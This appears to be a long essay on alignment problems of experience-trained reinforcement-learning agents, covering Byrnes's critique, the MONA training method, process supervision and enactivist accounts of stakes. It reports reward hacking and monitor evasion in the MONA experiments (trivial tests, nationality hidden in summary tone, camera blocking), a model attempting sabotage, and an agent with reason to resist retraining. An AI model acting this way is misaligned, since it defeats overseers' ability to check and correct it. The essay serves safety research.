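Byrnes explains why he expects indifference with the example of watching a man called Ahmed stand in a queue and get an ice cream. The observer learns that the queue leads to ice cream, but this is a reason to join only if the observer already likes ice cream. Most people also feel some urge to copy others, especially people they admire, because humans have innate social drives. An agent without those drives could understand exactly what Ahmed wants and feels without caring about any of it. It might behave well in the 95% of situations where that served its aims, but this would give it no reason to behave well in the other 5%.

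Byrnes does not expect the same of present language models. In pretraining, a text in which the next letter is "a" trains the model to output "a", so the model directly learns to do what it observes people doing. It picks up human habits this way, including kindness, and Byrnes accepts the generally decent behaviour of these models as some evidence that they are safe. He thinks an agent that learns from its own rewards would imitate people only when it had a reason to.

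The contrast is convincing for an agent whose behaviour comes entirely from reinforcement learning, as Byrnes assumes. The 2025 paper does not require such an agent. AlphaProof began with human proofs, and Silver and Sutton allow their agents to use a language model's reasoning while planning. An agent built that way would start with some human habits, though later training can damage them. The Anthropic model that learned to cheat on coding tests was also first trained on human text, and it went on to attempt sabotage.

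Silver's company has since moved closer to the case that worries Byrnes. Its planned system will learn even elementary motor skills from its own experience, according to Huang and Lin, so it would not inherit human habits.

Kindness may not have to be instrumental in an agent without social drives. Byrnes himself says in the comments that agents tend to want the real-world things that came just before their rewards, rather than the reward signal itself. An agent that earned its rewards by helping people might come to value helping them. He answers that the agent keeps learning, and if manipulating people ever brings more reward than helping them, further training will favour manipulation.

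### The case for ordinary debugging

Several readers of Byrnes's post expected debugging to keep working. One suggested that a supporter of Silver might reply that alignment is a real problem and the two-level scheme doesn't solve it, but that researchers will have time to improve the scheme before any AI can do irreparable damage. Byrnes answered that nobody knows whether the problem has a practical solution.

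Another reader argued that cheating would hold back the AI companies themselves. If a company assigned a million AI researchers to automate AI research, and they produced papers that looked good but didn't work, progress would stall until the company solved specification gaming. The solution would also help with alignment.

Byrnes replied with the example of an AI that has to earn a billion dollars. Its owner presses a reward button only after the money has arrived and a waiting period has passed. The owner doesn't need to understand the business, just as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. Byrnes thinks companies could get very profitable work from AI this way until the AI could seize the button. He doesn't think the button would produce good alignment research, because people often accept wrong arguments about alignment.

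The exchange suggests that capability can advance faster than alignment wherever results are easy to check. But the billion dollars is harder to check than an umbrella, because the owner couldn't tell from a bank balance whether the AI earned the money by fraud. The owner would then face the problem of undetected lies again.

According to a further comment, the danger depends on when patches stop working. If they stop working before AI can automate AI research, companies will have to invest in alignment to make any progress. If they stop working much later, AI may already have helped to solve the problem. The dangerous case is if they stop working in between, when AI can speed up AI research but can't yet be relied on for alignment research.

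### Correction in practice

Developers have repeatedly corrected faulty training, sometimes before release. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o within days of its public release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026).

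This is good evidence that a company can find misalignment in a very capable model and act on it, even when doing so somewhat hurts the company's own interests. It does little to settle the dispute, because Byrnes also expects corrections to succeed at this stage. He predicts that companies will patch each warning sign, congratulate themselves and carry on until an agent successfully hides its aims. A better test would be to give a capable model a hidden aim and see whether testers who knew nothing about it could find and remove it.

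OpenAI could also withhold the model because it ran its tests before release. Silver and Sutton's agents would keep learning for years after release, so an agent that passed every test in January might behave differently by June. Developers would have to repeat the tests throughout the agent's life and remain able to undo what it had learned.

Some researchers think there is little time left for any of this. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported the remark that month in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...*. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. This is one expert's forecast, though he is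 well placed to make it. The worry is broader than Byrnes's because it concerns how developers train models now and does not depend on a future agent with no human data.

### Sutton on succession, Silver on simulation

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X on 25 April 2025, and Byrnes responded in a thread. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that Sutton said at a Shanghai conference in September 2025 that fear of AI is exaggerated, and that organisations and people who benefit from the fear stoke it. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton pointed out that the AIs people fear don't exist yet, and asked whether people were just treating them as "the other". Byrnes fairly responds that Sutton himself predicts the abilities of future AIs from their algorithms, so he can hardly object when others predict their dangers in the same way.

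Sutton also has a different aim. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued at a 2023 event in Toronto that it may one day be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI agents autonomy. In his interview with Patel, he said that succession to AI, or to people enhanced by it, is inevitable. He reasoned that no single body speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

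Even if all of this is true, it doesn't tell us how those beings would treat people, and Byrnes wants to settle that in advance. He thinks Sutton sees only two options, building superintelligence as fast as possible or preventing it forever through a world dictatorship, and overlooks the option of building it to care about people. Byrnes rejects the charge that Sutton hopes for human extinction.

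Silver is more worried than Sutton, and has said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. His answer at Ineffable is to develop agents inside simulations. He told WIRED in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026) that this will let researchers watch how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones. Wojciech Czarnecki, who will oversee the company's science team, studied at DeepMind how groups of agents learn to cooperate or compete.

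Simulation has one important advantage over the 2025 paper's approach: an agent's early mistakes harm nobody, and researchers can stop it at any time. But it is a weaker test of the agent's character, because an agent that had only met simulated people might behave differently with real ones. A capable agent might also work out that it was in a simulation and behave well until it left. Unlike language models, an agent trained without human data would at least not have read about this possibility.

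### Designing reward functions

Since December 2025, Byrnes has tried to turn his criticism into a research programme. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* begins with how much a tiny piece of code can change what an agent learns to do. An agent like AlphaZero that gets +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing becomes very good at winning, but swapping the two numbers makes it very good at losing, which takes quite different skills. Yet a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. Byrnes sees the same neglect in neuroscience, where researchers study how the brain learns from rewards much more than how it produces them. He wants both fields to work out how the human reward function leads, at least sometimes, to compassion and respect for norms.

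*Reward Function Design* (2025), a companion post, collects Byrnes's ideas so far. The most promising is a reward that depends on what an agent is thinking as well as on what it does. People feel proud when they imagine a friend's approval, and they feel bad about a distant friend's suffering. Byrnes suspects that one part of the brain roughly detects what the rest is thinking and issues rewards based on that. A similar mechanism in an AI could penalise an intention to deceive before the agent told any lie, so the penalty would no longer depend on somebody catching the lie. A reader of his April post pointed out that the agent might learn to think in forms that the mechanism fails to recognise. This would be more likely if agents discovered non-human ways of thinking, as Silver and Sutton hope they will.

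A signal can also disappear while the problem remains. Someone who sees a large spider and closes their eyes is still uneasy. If the brain's penalty depended only on seeing spiders, people would learn that closing their eyes solves the problem. Byrnes thinks the brain extends the penalty to the belief that a spider is nearby. Silver's distress signals need the same extension, since a reward based only on complaints is the same for a user who has given up complaining as for a satisfied one.

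Byrnes also suggests that an agent could care about how it reaches a goal. For example, an agent that makes paperclips might score each plan on how many paperclips it produces and on whether people remain in control throughout. The score has to cover the whole plan, because an agent that only needed people to be in control at the end could take power and hand it back later.

Byrnes's remaining proposal exposes a conflict in Silver and Sutton's plan. Continued learning brings an agent's values closer to its reward, which corrects goal misgeneralisation but also teaches the agent to exploit flaws in the reward. Engineers could stop or limit learning before this exploitation began, but the agent would then keep any mistaken values it still had. Byrnes has no solution, and his programme consists of ideas and hypotheses about the brain that still need to be tested by experiment.

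In February 2026, Byrnes returned to the reasons for his pessimism in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He argues that an AI that could found and run companies for years would have to find very unlikely sequences of actions. He knows of only two ways to do that, which are imitating people who have the skill and searching for whatever actions bring about a desired result. Imitation copies people's restraint along with their skill, but search is ruthless by default. That is harmless in a chess program, but an agent that searches for ways to make someone happy may decide to drug them.

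Byrnes argues that superintelligence will need search, whether or not it comes from language models. He expects it to come from something else, because he thinks language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation and can't go far beyond human knowledge. He cites Yue and colleagues' results in support. Nine months after his post, however, Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, which makes this part of Byrnes's view harder to defend. The proof doesn't refute his whole argument, because he also says that language models could reach superintelligence by relying more on search, and would become ruthless in the process.

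One reader objected that a language model trained further with reinforcement learning might pursue results while keeping the human-like goals it started with. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend thousands of years in a sealed virtual world. To make progress, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks this choice would have to depend on results. Over the centuries, the influence of the original human text would fade.

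People also keep ideas because they work, yet most people have not become ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to the social drives that every generation is born with. A sealed box of language models would have nothing to renew such drives, but real developers can continue to train models on human text or to include people's judgement of an agent's plans in its reward.

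## The safety case for keeping human prejudgement

Counting people's judgement of a plan towards an agent's reward brings back the human prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to remove. They see it as a defect because raters reject good ideas they don't understand. Some safety researchers value it because raters also reject harmful ideas that nobody understands. DeepMind had researchers on both sides of this disagreement. Three months before Silver and Sutton's paper, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, January 2025) described a training method that gives agents no incentive to learn strategies people can't follow.

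### Outcomes and process

*The spectrum* (2022), an essay by the research organisation Ought, distinguishes outcome supervision from process supervision. Under outcome supervision, developers train a system on how well things turned out. Under process supervision, they train it on whether each step was sensible, without looking at the final result. For example, an AI that advises a business could learn from the profits that followed its product launches, or from a supervisor who uses AI tools to examine each proposal beforehand. Grounded reward is a form of outcome supervision, while human prejudgement is closer to process supervision.

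People already rely on process when they can't learn from results. Engineers had no earlier launches like the James Webb Space Telescope's to go by, but they expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Ought argues that AI will need the same approach for questions such as a vaccine's effects over decades. It also prefers process because a capable system may learn to game any measure of outcomes.

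Early experiments with feedback on reasoning steps in mathematics gave mixed results. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that training on final answers led to about as few wrong answers as training on the steps, with less labelling, but that correct reasoning required feedback on the steps. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported a new best result from rewarding each correct step. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Pan and colleagues, 2023) found that rewarding steps helped on simple problems but hurt on harder ones.

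These studies tested whether feedback on steps makes a model better at mathematics, not whether it stops an agent from gaming its reward. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because in ordinary reinforcement learning an agent can score well on every step and still learn to choose its early steps to get a later reward.

### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano had proposed a more radical change in 2014. In his essay *Approval directed agents*, copied on Arbital, he imagines a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate it after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Arthur has no further goal. In chess, he would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if better ones exist.

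Christiano accepts that whichever of Arthur and Hugh is less capable limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. But the ratings are mostly hypothetical, so Hugh can be much more capable than a busy person, with hours for each decision, powerful computers and many assistants. He can also judge smaller decisions, such as which lines of play a chess program should explore, and the combined system may then play far better than he does. Arthur could even help design a better overseer.

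The main attraction of human prejudgement is that its failures are easier to notice. If Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur, the agent, becomes careless too, and people soon notice. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the mistake. One of Christiano's own doubts is whether anyone can build an intelligent agent of this kind without goal-directed behaviour appearing somewhere inside it.

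### How MONA works

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it turns Christiano's idea into a training method. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent takes one step, such as a single turn of a dialogue.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, forecasts how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what actually follows.
3. Training adjusts the agent's choice of that step using only the forecast and any immediate reward.
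4. The agent takes its next step, and later rewards never affect the training of earlier ones.

Ordinary training increases the whole return, whereas MONA increases only r₁ + a₁, where r₁ is the immediate reward and a₁ is the overseer's approval. An agent trained this way can still carry out a long plan, because the overseer can approve the first step of a five-year project, but the foresight has to come from the overseer. The approval serves as a value function, so MONA makes, by design, the substitution that Silver and Sutton criticise in RLHF.

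In one of the experiments, an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer checks that each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests cover the whole problem. Test writing carries a tenth of the weight of the code. Suppose all the tests are valid, and the code passes 60% of a varied set or 100% of an easy one:

Varied tests: 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7

Easy tests: 0.1 + 1 = 1.1

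Ordinary training favours the easy tests. Under MONA, writing the tests earns a reward of 0.1 either way, so the agent gains nothing by making them easy, even though the overseer has never noticed the trick. MONA doesn't push the agent towards varied tests either, so their quality presumably depends on what the underlying language model tends to write.

Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of trick multi-step reward hacking, meaning that it takes at least two steps. They prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, its immediate reward and its approval. A fitness assistant trained with MONA would gain nothing next week from talking the user out of complaining today, but it would still gain from making today's suggestion look better to the overseer than it is.

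### The experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on two language-model tasks and one task on a small grid. In the language-model tasks, MONA and the comparison method received identical rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected earlier steps.

The coding task used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The agent was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the researchers told to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. When asked to sort a list, it wrote ten identical tests that used an already sorted list, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. It scored lower on its own tests but higher on good tests that the researchers held back.

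In the second task, the agent summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any hint of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that every Welsh applicant should be accepted and every English one rejected, while comparing income with expenses gave the right answer only 70% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most:

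(0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × −1) = 0.4

The MONA agent reached roughly that level. The ordinary agent exceeded it by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, where the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. For example, one applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. The agent described her debt-to-income ratio as very low when she was listed as Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income after the researchers changed her nationality to English.

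The monitor may not have caused this concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the ordinary agent still did not mention it. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality.

In the grid experiment, an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the round when it detected a box going in, but an agent that first blocked the camera could push in both boxes and collect two rewards. Agents trained to look far ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. This result is the weakest of the three, because the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already behaved as they wanted.

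The MONA paper also describes an auction in which two agents could collude over several rounds. The ordinary agents tried various forms of collusion but never settled on one, so the task couldn't show whether MONA prevents collusion.

The experiments are good evidence that cutting the link between steps removes the incentive to exploit it, but they are much weaker evidence about long, realistic work. In a companion post, *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say they worked to make the cheating easy to produce and observe. Shah added in the comments that more realistic tasks had been too hard to train on at the time, and that the core team had moved on to other work.

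### When approval is grounded

Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues bears most directly on Silver and Sutton's proposal. It tested an obvious way to improve the overseer's forecasts, which is to find out what happens next. On the loan task, they gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen copy detected it. Grounding the approval in outcomes had brought the cheating back, even though training was still myopic.

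This task used a deliberately flawed outcome measure that rewarded discrimination. The result shows that grounded approval passes on the flaws of the outcome measure, but not how serious those flaws would usually be.

Hindsight also has advantages. Farquhar and colleagues cite a proposal by Liang and others to show raters a simulated outcome of an AI's advice, which would make flattery less rewarding. MONA does not prevent flattery, because flattery takes only one step. In the coding task, the MONA agent sometimes used another single-step trick, writing a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to detect and usually less harmful, as long as developers keep each step small enough to judge.

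### The price in ability

MONA restores the ceiling on performance that Silver and Sutton object to. Farquhar and colleagues say it would make AlphaGo's move 37 difficult or impossible to achieve, because experts at the time didn't see the point of the move. They consider this limit acceptable only where the reward may be wrong. In Go the reward is exactly right, so a winning move is good even if it baffles experts. Elsewhere, a baffling strategy with a high reward might be a discovery or an exploit, and people may be unable to tell which.

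A MONA agent can outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true value function of an expert's policy, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. The agent could also work faster than people, or explain a new idea well enough for the overseer to approve it. The researchers nevertheless advise against using MONA on current systems, where they expect developers to catch most cheating by other means.

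Byrnes thinks the loss is much greater. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, an essay about an earlier form of the idea, he imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This might be exactly the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell it from a thousand similar ones. The auditor would have to redo much of the project to judge that step.

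Gathering information is even harder. Suppose the AI asks for $225 to buy a laser safety standard because it is unsure of a rule. The auditor can't see whether the AI is unsure, so training rewards requests that look useful to the auditor, which may not be the ones the AI needs.

Shah's comments suggest a partial answer. The overseer can see the history of the task, and for an agent that uses a computer, Shah would also show the overseer the immediate result of each action. An overseer who wrongly approved a click on a restaurant's menu would see the wrong page and approve going back. This adds a small amount of grounding, and it should work well for booking a table. It helps less with the aeroplane, where the value of a question may not be clear for months.

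Byrnes grants that the method solves a narrow problem, in which people unknowingly reward small acts of power-seeking until they grow into large ones. He doesn't think it settles the agent's goals, because forecasting approval involves forecasting the future, and an agent could come to care about that future for its own sake. But his main objection is that the method would make the agent less capable. "I mainly rule out MONA for capabilities reasons," he wrote in the comments under *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*.

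This puts him in an uncomfortable position between the two DeepMind groups. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he says that creative long-term plans people don't understand are good for capabilities and bad for safety. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that AI of human-level generality probably needs long-term goals, but says so "in a resigned tone of voice". His estimate of the capability lost by ruling out such plans rests on thought experiments about a kind of agent that doesn't exist yet, and he worries that his complaints may have good answers. The aeroplane example is persuasive for work that depends on months of accumulated context, but much less so for work an outsider can check in an afternoon.

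### Mixtures

Developers could use outcome rewards where a reliable checker exists and advance approval everywhere else. The coding experiment is a small example, since the overseer judged the tests in advance and the program's reward came from running it. The combination worked because the program's reward was never applied to the step in which the agent wrote the tests. The ordinary agent received the same two rewards without that separation and cheated.

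The agent must also be unable to manipulate the checker. Lean meets this condition fairly well for proofs, but ordinary code tests often don't. Anthropic showed this in an experiment where a model learned to cheat on such tests.

Another option is to count real rewards for the next few steps and use the overseer's forecast for everything after that. On the grid, agents with a very short horizon sometimes failed the task, those with a somewhat longer one behaved as intended, and those with the longest horizons blocked the camera. Even when the researchers made the forecasts very noisy, some horizon gave good performance without cheating. But the researchers knew what cheating looked like, whereas developers working on an unfamiliar task might learn that the horizon was too long only by catching the agent cheating. MONA is intended for cases where they can't catch it.

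Ought suggests a different division of labor for the business adviser. People would first pick several actions that look good, and a model trained on long-term results would choose among them. This approach would use experience while keeping the human veto, although Ought offers no test of the approach. It also wouldn't have produced move 37, because the experts would have left that move off the list.

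Any such mixture may be hard to maintain. Ought points out that developers can almost always improve a system's performance on a measure by training the whole system on it, and that structured systems for vision and language lost out to systems trained this way. It expects people to switch to process supervision for the most important uses if early advanced systems cause trouble, but only if the methods are good enough by then.

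## Whether grounded reward gives an agent something at stake

A fitness assistant can succeed or fail by its reward, but failure isn't necessarily bad for the assistant. When a reward goes wrong, it most obviously harms people. Silver and Sutton's agents would have long streams of experience, as humans and other animals do, but animals also have a great deal to lose. Whether the agents can gain or lose anything themselves affects how far the comparison with animals holds and what people might owe them.

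### Stakes, goals and feelings

An agent has a stake in an outcome if the outcome can be good or bad for the agent itself. A chess program has a goal, because it picks moves that make winning more likely, but losing leaves it no worse off. Its human opponent, by contrast, may lose prize money. An outcome can also affect something that has no stake in it, as when rust destroys a bicycle and the owner bears the loss.

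Having a stake also differs from feeling something. Drought is bad for an oak in a fairly literal sense, though few people think the oak suffers. A patient under general anaesthetic feels nothing, but the operation could still greatly help or harm them. Feelings may be one way to have a stake, since pain is bad for whoever feels it, but they don't seem to be the only way.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an outcome good for someone. Some think an outcome is good for someone if it gives them what they want, which would make having something at stake much closer to having a goal. Enactivists start instead from what a living thing must do to stay alive.

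### Having to keep going

Enactivism is an approach in cognitive science that explains the mind through a living body's activity in its surroundings. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced it in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). Its account of stakes draws most on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who compared animals with target-seeking torpedoes in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Both sense their surroundings and steer towards something. But a torpedo exists just as fully when its motor is off, while an organism "has to keep going" because its existence consists in its activity and can end at any time. Jonas concluded that only the organism is concerned with existing.

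*Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) distinguishes "being by being" from "being by doing". A machine has the first kind of existence because it can exist without acting. A living cell has the second, because it exists only as long as it takes in food, replaces its parts and repairs its membrane. Enactivists call this condition precariousness, meaning that the system falls apart unless its own activity keeps it going. A vase is fragile but not precarious, because it doesn't have to do anything to stay whole.

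The argument from precariousness to stakes has four steps:

1. A living system exists only as long as its own activity keeps it going.
2. Events can help or hinder that activity.
3. Events can therefore be good or bad for the system, whatever an observer thinks of them.
4. This standard of good and bad comes from the system's own organisation, so it is the system's own.

In *Life after Kant* (2002), Andreas Weber and Varela traced the argument back to Kant's idea of a natural purpose, something that is both cause and effect of itself. Kant's example was a tree, which grows leaves that keep the tree alive. He doubted that science could fully explain such a thing. Weber and Varela thought it could, using autopoiesis, Varela and Humberto Maturana's theory of living systems as networks of processes that produce their own parts.

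Autopoiesis alone distinguishes only between staying alive and dying, so it can't explain how life gets better or worse for an animal in no immediate danger. Di Paolo's *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005) therefore added adaptivity, a system's ability to detect that it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive and change course before it gets there. On this account, thirst can be bad for an animal long before it is fatal. Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007) applied the same reasoning to perception. Sugar is an ordinary molecule, but it is food to a bacterium swimming towards it, because of what the bacterium needs to stay alive.

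Froese and Ziemke use the argument against the common shortcut in robotics of giving a robot extra inputs and calling them motivations. They discuss a robot with two such inputs, for hunger and thirst. The inputs changed the robot's behavior, but in their view only observers could take them for hunger and thirst. The same objection would apply to a reward, whether it came from a rater or a heart-rate monitor.

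The argument has gaps, especially at the third step. Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that a precarious existence does not logically entail a meaningful point of view, and they ask readers to judge the claim by how well the whole theory fits together. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2022) objects that autocatalysis, in which a chemical reaction's products speed up the reaction, fits the definition of a self-producing system without being alive. A candle flame raises a similar problem, because it lasts only by melting and burning wax, yet nobody thinks it is bad for the flame to go out.

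A candle flame is precarious but not adaptive, since it can't detect that the wax is running low and look for more. Precariousness alone therefore seems not to be enough to create a stake. It could still be necessary, which would cast doubt on the claim that an agent has a stake just because it has a reward.

### The case for grounded reward

Grounded reward makes an agent more like an organism in some ways. A bacterium that swims away from food will starve, regardless of how anyone judges its behavior. A grounded reward likewise depends on the results of the agent's advice.

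The stream matters too, because without resets an agent has to deal with the situation its mistakes have created. Suppose a fitness assistant normally earns a reward of 1 a day. It suggests a run that strains the user's knee, and the reward drops to 0.5 for 30 days. With the discount factor γ at 0.9, the mistake costs:

If each day is a separate episode: 0.5

In a continuing stream: 0.5 × (1 − 0.9³⁰) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 4.8

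In the first case, training penalizes the suggestion only for results on the day the assistant made it, while in the second it counts the whole month, which makes the penalty nearly ten times as large.

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) see a real likeness between reinforcement learning agents and living things. They contrast these agents with control systems such as thermostats. A control system registers how far it is from its target at each moment, whereas a reinforcement learning agent assesses a whole course of behaviour by its consequences, including delayed ones. This brings reinforcement learning closer to the enactivist view that an organism's actions succeed or fail by their consequences for its life.

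Such an agent would also have its own history. Sutton told Patel that nobody can teach an agent everything in advance, because it has to learn the peculiarities of its own life and of the people it works with. After two years with one user, a fitness assistant would know things no other assistant knew, and it might seem to have something to lose.

This is a good reason to think that such an agent learns more like an animal does, but a weaker reason to think that it has something at stake. The knee injury lowered the assistant's return by 4.8, but that is bad for the assistant only if its return matters to it, which is the point in dispute.

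### The user's heart

In Silver and Sutton's examples, the consequences fall on the people the agents serve. The health assistant's reward depends on the user's heart, and bad advice may make the user ill while the assistant keeps running on the same servers. Likewise, the language pupil is the one who fails the exam, and the patient is the one who has the headache. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes hunger, pleasure and pain, but every bodily example they develop involves a person's body.

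A doctor can have a stake in other people's health because it affects the doctor's reputation and income, and perhaps because the doctor cares about the patients. These things matter to the doctor as someone who already has a life to lead. An assistant would need a similar connection between the user's health and its own good, and a reward based on the user's heart rate doesn't provide one.

Developers could link reward to survival by deleting agents that perform badly. In the Capture the Flag experiment, the system replaced weak agents, so winning helped an agent survive. This link came from the replacement rule rather than the reward, because the same reward without the rule would have left every agent in place. Even with the rule, an agent did nothing to maintain itself between replacements, and its stored numbers stayed where they were.

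### Reversing the reward

Suppose engineers reverse the sign of the fitness assistant's reward and train a new copy from scratch. Whenever the original would earn 1, the copy earns −1. Its return G′ is then the negative of the original return G:

G′ = (−r₁) + γ(−r₂) + γ²(−r₃) + … = −G

The copy ranks plans in the opposite order from the original, but it learns in exactly the same way. In the earlier example of temporal difference learning, an agent corrected a prediction of 4 to 4.085. With every sign reversed, the same steps correct −4 to −4.085. Given enough practice, the copy should become about as good at ruining the user's fitness as the original is at improving it.

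Byrnes used the same swap, in a board game, to show how strongly a reward shapes behaviour. The swap also shows how little the reward has to do with whether the agent keeps running. Both fitness assistants take up the same memory, use about the same electricity and can run for the same length of time. People may still decide to switch off the reversed one sooner if they notice what it is doing.

If an animal's hunger were reversed, so that eating felt worse the emptier its stomach was, the animal would learn to avoid food, and the better it learned, the sooner it would die. Hunger has to drive an animal towards food because it helps keep that animal alive. An artificial agent's reward is not constrained in this way, even if it is grounded, because engineers can put a minus sign in front of a heart-rate reading as easily as in front of an expert's rating.

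The test is limited because it assumes that persistence is what matters. Someone who believes that well-being consists in getting what one wants could reply that the original assistant has a stake in the user's good health and the copy has a stake in the user's bad health. Reversing the reward would then change what is good for the agent, as a change of taste can for a person. The test can't refute this view. But on this view, the assistant has a stake only if it wants things in the sense that matters for well-being. If being trained towards a target were enough for that, every chess program trained to win would have a stake in its games.

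### Backups and retraining

Death is final for an organism, but engineers can restore an artificial agent from a saved copy. If they save the fitness assistant every Monday and a fault destroys it on Thursday, they can load Monday's copy, and the assistant loses three days of learning. Nobody can restore the user's knee from a copy. Silver and Sutton's stream of experience has no resets only because its designers choose not to reset it.

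An agent with a backup may still have something to lose. A person whose last backup was three days old would presumably still mind losing the memories made since then, and might not regard the restored copy as the same person. Removing the backups would make an agent fragile, like the vase, but not precarious, because it still wouldn't have to do anything to continue existing.

Sutton has described a kind of loss that doesn't require a hardware fault. He asked Patel to imagine an AI that sends off a copy of itself to study something, such as Indonesia, and then absorbs what the copy has learned. The new material might contain viruses or hidden goals that change the AI so much that absorbing it "could be your destruction", even though the program would keep running.

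If that counts as destruction, ordinary training might count as a mild form of it, since every update replaces the network with a slightly different one. Whether a change is a loss depends on the standard used to judge it. An assistant that planned by its old reward weights would have a reason to resist new ones, but that reason would come from its goal and wouldn't show that the change had harmed it. Nothing about the machine makes the old weights more its own than the new ones, either. Scrambling a cell's genes soon destroys the cell, but a computer can store random weights as safely as trained ones.

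Learned skill is a better candidate for something an agent has at stake. Because of catastrophic forgetting, a network keeps some of its skills only as long as it uses them. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) discusses a related enactivist proposal for artificial agents with "sensorimotor autonomy", meaning stable patterns of sensing and moving that sustain themselves, much as habits do. Such patterns might ground values and goals even in an agent without a metabolism.

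A habit that disappears without use is at least precarious. But forgetting is a fault that engineers want to remove, and the agent doesn't organise its activity around preventing it. Losing a skill also wouldn't change the fitness assistant's reward unless the loss affected the user's readings.

### Sutton's own position

Sutton doesn't claim that an agent's reward must come from its own needs. When Patel asked what the reward would be for a general agent that learns continually, Sutton replied, "The reward function is arbitrary." In chess it is winning, for a squirrel it may have to do with nuts, and for animals in general it is gaining pleasure and avoiding pain. He would also include a reward for understanding the environment better. He presumably meant that the theory works with any reward, not that the choice is unimportant. The reversal test also depends on the theory working with any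 reward.

According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Sutton proposed in 2004 that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a number that the agent receives. This "reward hypothesis" also doesn't specify who or what sends the number.

Rafiee and Sutton address the matter directly by dividing it into two questions. One is whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour. The other is whether the criteria for success come from the agent itself or from outside. Their answers for different kinds of system are roughly these:

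| System | Does it evaluate its own behaviour? | Are the criteria its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | No, it depends on labels from people | No |
| Classical planning | Only by checking whether it has met fixed conditions | No |
| Control systems | Yes, by its distance from a target at each moment | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, by what its behaviour leads to over time | No, they come from the reward function |
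| Curiosity and similar internal rewards | Yes | Partly, since people fix less in advance |
| Living organisms, on the enactive view | Yes | Yes, they come from the need to stay alive |

Rafiee and Sutton conclude that reinforcement learning resembles enactive ideas in structure but isn't equivalent to them, and that nobody has yet achieved full autonomy in the enactive sense. The concession is significant because Sutton made it a year after he and Silver compared their agents' streams of experience with animal lives. Grounding doesn't change the entry for reinforcement learning in the last column, because people still decide to base the reward on heart rate, and in the two-level scheme the user can keep changing that decision.

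The "yes" for self-evaluation is perhaps generous. The agent's value function estimates how well things are going, but it learns to do this from rewards the agent didn't set. The agent evaluates itself in much the same sense as a pupil who marks their own homework with the teacher's answer sheet.

Rafiee and Sutton ask what self-maintenance would mean for an AI. They suggest it might maintain its battery charge, the condition of its hardware or the skills it has learned, but they don't choose between these. They also don't offer a design for an agent that sets its own criteria.

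### Evolution as an outside designer

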